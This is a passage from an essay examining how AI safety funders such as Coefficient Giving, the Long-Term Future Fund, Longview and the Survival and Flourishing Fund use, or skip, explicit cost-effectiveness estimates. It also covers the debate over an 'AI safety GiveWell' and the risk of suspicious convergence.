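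Sempere suggested that the funding continued because of inertia, the awkwardness of ending a bet on a particular person, and a wish to let grantees down gently. Staff told him that the main reasons for starting it had been early calculations, the chance to learn, and the chance to influence how other money was spent. Some outsiders suspected that the funders were motivated by politics or a desire to look less strange. Sempere could not decide how far the stated reasons were the real ones.

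His remedies would make the tests easier to apply. Open Philanthropy could pay critics to attack a new programme, or let trusted advisers bet on whether it would later regret a decision. At the time, its officers made about one prediction per $1 million granted and graded their own predictions. Most of these were about single grants, so even perfect grades on them would not have shown whether the whole programme was a mistake.

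### What AI safety funders disclose

Less is public about AI safety, but calculations for catastrophic risks exist. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, adapted the guidance that Open Philanthropy gave its programme officers. Investigators sometimes included a back-of-the-envelope calculation in their write-ups, and the longtermist ones focused on how much a grant might lower the chance of a global catastrophe. Investigators also had to set out the best argument that the grant would achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy encouraged them to make checkable predictions, which it had stopped publishing but still used when deciding on renewals. This practice compared predictions with outcomes, but only for what grantees did, not for how much risk they removed.

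Decisions have since become faster. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that a typical grant in AI safety or biosecurity needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It had also shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. That leaves enough time for a rough model, which can take a couple of hours. But when an investigator has fewer people to persuade, someone is less likely to challenge a convenient assumption.

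A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker described the job in March 2026, after two and a half years on its AI governance team. The work consisted of assessing and reshaping proposals, spotting gaps in the field and finding people to fill them, advising grantees, writing strategy memos and hiring. The grantmaker listed good judgement of people among the main qualifications and mentioned back-of-the-envelope calculations only as an exercise for readers considering the career. The description was meant to recruit people, so it may leave out routine paperwork, but it does not suggest that modelling is a large part of the job.

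The same grantmaker regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. A rejection may therefore have nothing to do with a proposal's estimated cost-effectiveness. There is some evidence that funders also reject proposals for offering too little value. In May 2026 a manager at Coefficient Giving explained that some good organisations still had funding gaps because extra money, though useful, would fall below its "ROI bar", or minimum return on investment. The manager gave no figure for the bar and did not say how often staff calculate the return rather than judge it informally.

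In 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, guessed that the fund does explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Calculations may influence a larger share, because managers can reuse them. One manager had modelled whole classes of grants, such as websites and independent researchers, and then applied rules of thumb to each application.

Another manager compares each application with a grant that is only just worth making. If that grant costs $50,000 and the new one costs $200,000, the manager asks whether four grants like the cheaper one would do more good. This compares cost-effectiveness without measuring good in units. Managers also score applications from −5 to +5, and the fund makes a grant if the average score is above a threshold, which at one point rose from 2.0–2.5 to 2.9. A low average therefore stops a grant, but two managers may mean quite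 different amounts of good by a score of 3.

A manager there once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", or millionths of a catastrophe averted, so that a basis point would equal 100 micro-dooms. By 2025 he had decided that correct estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on their best qualitative judgement. He thought this was the standard view among grantmakers.

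In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of AI safety charities. An employee of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, replied that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs somewhat from GiveWell's. Longview also includes numerical predictions in its recommendations to donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead hires temporary evaluators. One of them said that evaluators spend a month or two looking into applicants and move millions of dollars based on common-sense judgements, such as that a group seems good and is short of money.

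| Funder | What is documented | What is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI work | Some calculations exist, staff refer to a minimum return, and predictions inform renewals | The minimum, the estimates and the predictions' accuracy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Perhaps 5%–20% of grants get an explicit calculation, and scores have a threshold | Most of the calculations, and how they affect scores |
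| Longview | It uses estimates and makes numerical predictions | The estimates, and any grants they stopped |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators' judgement moves millions of dollars | How many evaluators also calculate |

Applicants do not learn much more than the public does. Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund all turned down the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that stopped operating in 2025. None of their rejection letters contained an estimate, though Open Philanthropy's mentioned an especially high bar for lobbying groups. The group's director concluded that funders were relying on intuition. He may be right, but the funders' internal notes could be far more detailed than their letters to applicants.

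None of this is evidence that AI safety funders invent numbers to support decisions they have already made. They seem to grant much of their money without an explicit estimate, in which case they aren't using a number to justify the decision. Where estimates exist, outsiders can't tell when staff made them or whether anyone altered the inputs.

### The argument over an AI safety GiveWell

Trazzi wanted to know, for example, whether giving $10 million to an organisation would lower extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1% by 2035. If those are percentage points, that is $1 million to $10 million per basis point. Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce such a number with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said a modeller would have to make up very uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the result. He still thought such estimates were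 underrated and that people should put numbers on their beliefs more often.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, gave her own view of why cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety are scarce. She thought AI changes so quickly that an estimate soon goes out of date. A line of research may fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on trials that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to the estimates, and that comparisons with GiveWell's charities raise hard philosophical questions, such as how to count future people.

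Austin Chen of Manifund also pointed to social reasons. AI safety is a small field where opinions travel by word of mouth, and publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin. Few people are good at this kind of analysis. Open Philanthropy and Longview will have money to give whether or not they publish, while publishing exposes them to criticism.

Most of these reasons explain why funders do not publish models, not whether they use them. Zabel's point about speed counts against elaborate models, since an estimate that takes a year to produce is of little use if it is out of date in six months. It is a much weaker objection to a two-hour estimate that somebody can redo after an election. A funder's unwritten impression of a group goes out of date just as fast, and this is harder to notice. Her point about the audience may also be weaker now that many more people with AI wealth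 are deciding where to give.

Publishing a cost-effectiveness model can expose its errors, as happened with one of Dickens's own. He had recently built a model comparing the cost-effectiveness of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare, with that of ordinary animal advocacy. About two hours after he mentioned it in the discussion, a contributor to the benchmark replied that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what he had assumed.

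Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a single ranking was doomed, because people disagree too deeply about AI. He thought it might be more productive to group the main worldviews and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if each were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator produces these estimates of the basis points of risk removed by $1 million:

| | If governments regulate AI in time | If companies alone decide |
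|---|---|---|
| Policy group | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Technical research group | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A donor who thinks there is a probability p that governments will act should prefer the policy group if

0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) > 0.03p + 0.04(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 30%. Two donors who put it at 40% and 80% disagree a great deal about the future but should make the same grant. If they put it at 20% and 40%, they should make different ones, and they know which question to argue about. The four numbers in the table are still guesses, though, and an evaluator who wants a particular answer can choose worldviews that favour it.

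The idea of a GiveWell for AI safety has produced little. By April 2026, Manifund had published its study of AI safety YouTubers and had nothing similar in preparation, although Chen said he would love to see more work of this kind. Some new projects instead help donors choose whom to trust. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that has completed its first round of grants, lets donors defer to evaluators with strong track records. In AI safety, such a record can include finding groups that later did good work, but not a measured reduction in risk.

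### Suspicious convergence

Suppose someone concludes that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts, and then that it is also the best way to promote human welfare. Gregory Lewis, who also made one of the early estimates for existential-risk work, used an example like this to warn against "suspicious convergence". The best option by one standard is seldom the best by a very different one, so someone who keeps finding that it is has probably stopped looking at the alternatives.

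If 20 causes are ranked by two unrelated standards, the chance that the same cause comes first in both is 1 in 20. With three standards it is 1 in 400. Related standards will agree more often. An AI catastrophe would kill people alive today and also prevent future generations from existing, so AI safety work could look good by both standards without much surprise. It would be more surprising if the work were the best use of money by both, and the published estimates don't consistently show that. Several, including Lewis's, rank it below bed nets as a way to help people now alive.

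The warning also applies to reasons that change over time. A funder may start a programme for its expected results, then, when the results look weak, defend it for what it teaches, and finally defend it because grantees depend on the money. Each reason may be sound. The funder can guard against this shift by writing down at the start how much it would pay for the learning alone and what result would make it stop.

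Models can also be defended even if nobody acts on the total. Open Philanthropy uses optimistic and pessimistic versions to stress-test its thinking, and two people can use a model to find exactly where they disagree. Cockburn and a sceptic might agree on how many people a campaign would keep out of jail and differ only about how much it is worth to prevent a year in jail. More research on the campaign would not settle that disagreement. A cluster thinker, who gives any one model limited weight, can use models this way too.

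A single estimate can start such a discussion. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked attendees of a strategy summit how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. Much of the money for AI safety depends on that value, so a high chance seems to be a reason to spend or sell sooner. One commenter wondered whether this mattered, because the money may be less needed if AI stalls. Two funders could agree on the chance of a crash and still make opposite plans, and no forecast of share prices would settle their disagreement.

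This defence is fair if the disagreement leads to action, such as a smaller grant, a condition on the second payment or a call to somebody who knows the missing fact. Without a record of such action, an outsider cannot tell a stress test from a formality. The defence also limits how a funder can honestly use the total, because staff who ignored a figure of 3,000x when they chose a grant should not offer it to other donors as the reason to contribute.
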